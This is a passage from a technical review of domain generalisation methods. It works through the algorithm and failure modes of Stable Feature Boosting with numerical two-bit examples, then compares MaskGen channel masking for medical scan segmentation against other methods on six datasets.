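IRM gained nothing, presumably because its features no longer contained the colour. ERM's features did contain it, so ERM must have failed to improve for another reason, perhaps the limit of 20 training steps. On PACS, ACTIR had the highest accuracy before adaptation on three of the four styles, but on sketches it scored 62.1%, below ERM's 65.4%. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training styles, which all have colour, were too similar for the method to separate the features.

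### Without labels

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, replace the new labels with the stable head's own predictions. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Xₛ is stable, meaning that it satisfies sufficiency.
- Xₛ is informative about Y in the new domain.
- Xₛ and Xᵤ are independent given Y within each domain.

For two labels, the algorithm has five steps. The numbers are for the two-bit example at β = 0.9, with unlimited unlabelled data.

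1. The stable head gives each unlabelled case a probability p of the label +1, which is 0.75 if X1 = +1 and 0.25 if X1 = −1. The algorithm treats p as a noisy label, or "pseudo-label", that equals +1 with probability p.
2. It estimates how accurate the pseudo-labels are. Among cases whose true label is +1, the accuracy ε₁ is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, or 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625. The accuracy ε₀ for the other label is also 0.625.
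3. It fits a classifier that predicts the pseudo-label from Xᵤ. Shape and colour agree in 30% of cases, so when colour is +1 this classifier outputs 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40.
4. It corrects this output for the errors in the pseudo-labels. The probability of a true label +1 is (0.40 + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = 0.025/0.25 = 0.1.
5. It adds the log-odds from Xₛ and Xᵤ and subtracts the log prior odds, which it estimates from the mean of p. When both bits are +1, the result is 1.10 − 2.20 − 0 = −1.10, a probability of 0.25.

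The final predictor predicts the opposite of the colour and is wrong 10% of the time. This matches the lowest error possible with the full input, and it requires no new labels.

The correction in step 4 depends on conditional independence. A pseudo-label depends only on Xₛ, so its accuracy for a given true label does not vary with Xᵤ. The probability of a positive pseudo-label is then a linear function of the probability of a positive true label, and the correction inverts that function. Lipton and colleagues invert a similar equation to estimate label frequencies.

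Eastwood and colleagues prove that the final predictor converges to the full-input optimum as the unlabelled sample grows, provided that the classifier fitted in step 3 converges. The stable features can be very weak, because any dependence between Xₛ and Y makes ε₀ + ε₁ exceed 1. Weaker features require more data, however, because step 4 magnifies estimation errors more. In the example, step 4 multiplies an error in the value 0.40 by 4, but it would multiply such an error by 100 if shape were wrong 45% of the time.

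The full method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), learns Xₛ with a stability penalty such as IRM's and uses Jiang and Veitch's penalty to encourage conditional independence. It then calibrates the stable head. On the same two-bit data, adaptation raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%. On Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test-domain data. Simply training on the pseudo-labels gave 78.0% on Colored MNIST, adding the bias correction gave 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable head gave 84.9%. Repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels raised accuracy to 88.1%, although the convergence theorem doesn't cover repeated rounds. The researchers selected the trained models using labelled data from the test domain, so the accuracy of about 70% before adaptation may be optimistic.

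The gains were smaller on real images. Adaptation raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on each PACS style. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, SFB reached 90.3%, and ERM and IRM both reached 90.2%. In Jiang and Veitch's earlier experiment on these images, ACTIR reached 77.7% and ERM only 70.8%. Eastwood and colleagues raised ERM's accuracy by about 20 points with a lower learning rate and earlier stopping, so ACTIR's lead may reflect poor tuning of the other methods.

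### When the assumptions fail

Suppose that in a new domain the colour is a noisy copy of the shape, not the label, and matches the shape 70% of the time. Shape and colour are then no longer independent given the label. The unlabelled data look exactly like those of a domain with β = 0.1, where the bits also agree 70% of the time, so the algorithm estimates that colour matches the label in 90% of cases, when the true figure is 60%. The adapted predictor follows the colour and errs 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the stable head. No method could detect this error from the unlabelled data and the stable head alone. Eastwood and colleagues give a similar example to show that their theorem needs the conditional independence assumption.

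They also tested adaptation on synthetic data that violate the assumption because the stable bit directly influences the unstable one. Accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%. In these data, whether the two bits differ is a noisy copy of the label, with errors independent of the stable bit. A network that receives both bits can compute this feature, which satisfies the assumption exactly. This is a simpler explanation for the gain than their suggestion that a weaker condition may be enough.

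ACTIR reached only 43.5% on these data without adaptation. Eastwood and colleagues attribute this to its anti-causal assumption. But once the new feature replaces the unstable bit, the data have the same form as in the first synthetic task, where ACTIR succeeded, so the direction of causation alone cannot explain the failure. ACTIR may have had trouble learning the more complicated feature.

Li and colleagues point out that the stability assumption fails under label shift. If only 10% of labels are +1 in the new domain and β = 0.9, the algorithm, using the uncorrected shape head, estimates that 40% are +1. The adapted predictor errs 29.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the original head and 5.5% for the best predictor that uses the full input. Estimating the label frequencies and correcting the shape head first would solve the problem here, because the theorem only requires the head's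 probabilities to be correct in the new domain.

Li and colleagues instead build an adjustable label frequency into their method. They also train a predictor on the unstable features of each training domain and average these predictors, giving more weight to the domains that a new case resembles. This can help when the stable features are too weak to provide useful pseudo-labels. In the two-bit example, however, the colour bit has the same distribution in every domain, so it can't be used to tell which domain a case resembles. All the training predictors also predict the label that matches the colour, so no average of them can predict the opposite label, as is needed at β = 0.9. For that, the method still needs pseudo-labels from the stable features.

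A contaminated stable head causes a worse failure. Suppose the developer mistakes colour for the stable feature and shape for the unstable one. The head assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label that matches the colour. At β = 0.9, the algorithm estimates that shape matches the label only 21% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. It therefore treats disagreement between the two bits as further evidence for the label that matches the colour. The error stays at 90%, and the predictor becomes more confident in its most common mistakes.

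Experiments on Colored MNIST show the same effect. In a test domain where the colour always indicated the wrong label, retraining the whole ERM network on its own predictions lowered its accuracy from 7.6% to 0.0%. Where the colour always indicated the right label, retraining raised accuracy from 97.5% to 100%. Pseudo-labels strengthen whatever rule produced them, so unlabelled data cannot replace the evidence from the training domains about which features are stable.

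### Masking inputs instead of adapting

Hospitals often cannot adapt a model at every site, so Diaz and colleagues train a single network to outline organs, vessels and tumours in three-dimensional medical scans and keep it fixed after training. The network receives the raw image together with features from anatomix, a frozen model trained on synthetic scans to give similar outputs across scanners and image types. During training, their method, MaskGen, randomly sets some of these input channels to zero. Without this masking, the network could fit the training data from the image and largely ignore the anatomix features.

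Diaz and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which each training case gives the network the image, the stable features or both. The training loss is then a weighted sum of three risks, one for each type of case. A network that did not use the stable features would give the same output whenever the image was hidden, and using them would lower its loss on those cases. They prove that training therefore cannot settle at such a solution. The proof assumes that training on the stable features alone cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and that the updates from cases with both inputs do not oppose the updates from cases with only the stable features. They measured these updates on one dataset, and the directions were almost always compatible.

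This result concerns cases where the image is hidden, but the deployed network sees both inputs. In the two-bit example, an unrestricted network can tell a masked bit, which is 0, from a visible one, so it can use shape when colour is hidden and still follow colour, as ERM does, when both bits are visible. A linear predictor has to use the same weights in both situations, but it also follows colour when both bits are visible. With half of the inputs masked, least squares gives shape a weight of 0.39 and colour 0.63, so the prediction still has the same sign as the colour.

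Shape alone gives a log loss of 0.562 in every domain, while any fixed predictor that also uses colour has a higher loss at β = 0.5. No training procedure can therefore give such a predictor the same worst-case guarantee as shape alone. Diaz and colleagues conclude that stable features guarantee a minimum level of performance and that adding the image improves performance in any given domain. This does not follow from their propositions, because their limit on stable features comes from comparing a stable head with the best predictor for each domain separately, and one fixed network cannot be the best predictor in every domain.

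Their experiments test whether masking helps with the shifts that occur in practice. They measured the Dice score, as a percentage, on six datasets. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the regions' combined size. The table gives validation scores.

| Dataset | Training → new domain | Features only | Image and features, no masking | Image and features, half masked |
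|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | CT → MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | three MRI sequences → a fourth | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| CoW (brain arteries) | CT → MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| HVSMR (heart) | milder → severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| PanDG (abdomen) | one MRI phase → another | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate | some hospitals → others | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

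Stable features alone did not reliably beat a network trained on the image with strong augmentation. Adding the image without masking helped on three datasets and hurt on the other three. Masking half of the channels during training beat the unmasked combination on all six datasets and the features alone on five of them. Hiding the image from networks trained without masking lowered scores sharply on several datasets, while hiding the features had less effect. Training with masking made the networks less dependent on the image.

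On test data, MaskGen scored higher than all nine non-adapting methods on four of the six datasets. On PanDG, a method based on heavy augmentation scored 50.3 and MaskGen scored 46.0. With only five training scans from AMOS, MaskGen scored 53.4, compared with 5.4 for ERM on the image and 37.8 for the best competitor. But the stable features do not explain every gain. With the full AMOS training set, masking channels inside a network that took only the image as input gave 67.0, almost the same as MaskGen's 67.5. On CoW, the same masking gave 33.0, far below MaskGen's 47.8.

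Diaz and colleagues also compared MaskGen with their own versions of SFB and of Jiang and Veitch's method. Both combine a network trained on the image with another trained on the stable features. The table gives test scores.

| Dataset | ERM, image only | SFB | Jiang and Veitch, adapted version | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 57.4 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| BraTS | 38.9 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
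| CoW | 24.6 | 41.0 | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| HVSMR | 63.6 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| PanDG | 25.3 | 30.4 | 28.5 | 46.0 |
| Prostate | 83.0 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

MaskGen scored higher than both SFB and a version of Jiang and Veitch's method on four datasets without using any data from the test domain, but the comparison puts those two methods at a disadvantage. SFB's theorem requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label. Here the "unstable" input is the whole image, from which anatomix computes the stable features, so the two cannot be independent given the label unless the label completely determines the stable features. The version of Jiang and Veitch's method averages the two networks' outputs using a weight chosen on validation data. It does not refit the unstable part with labels from the test domain, the step that raised accuracy from 74.8% to 89.3% on the two-bit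 data.
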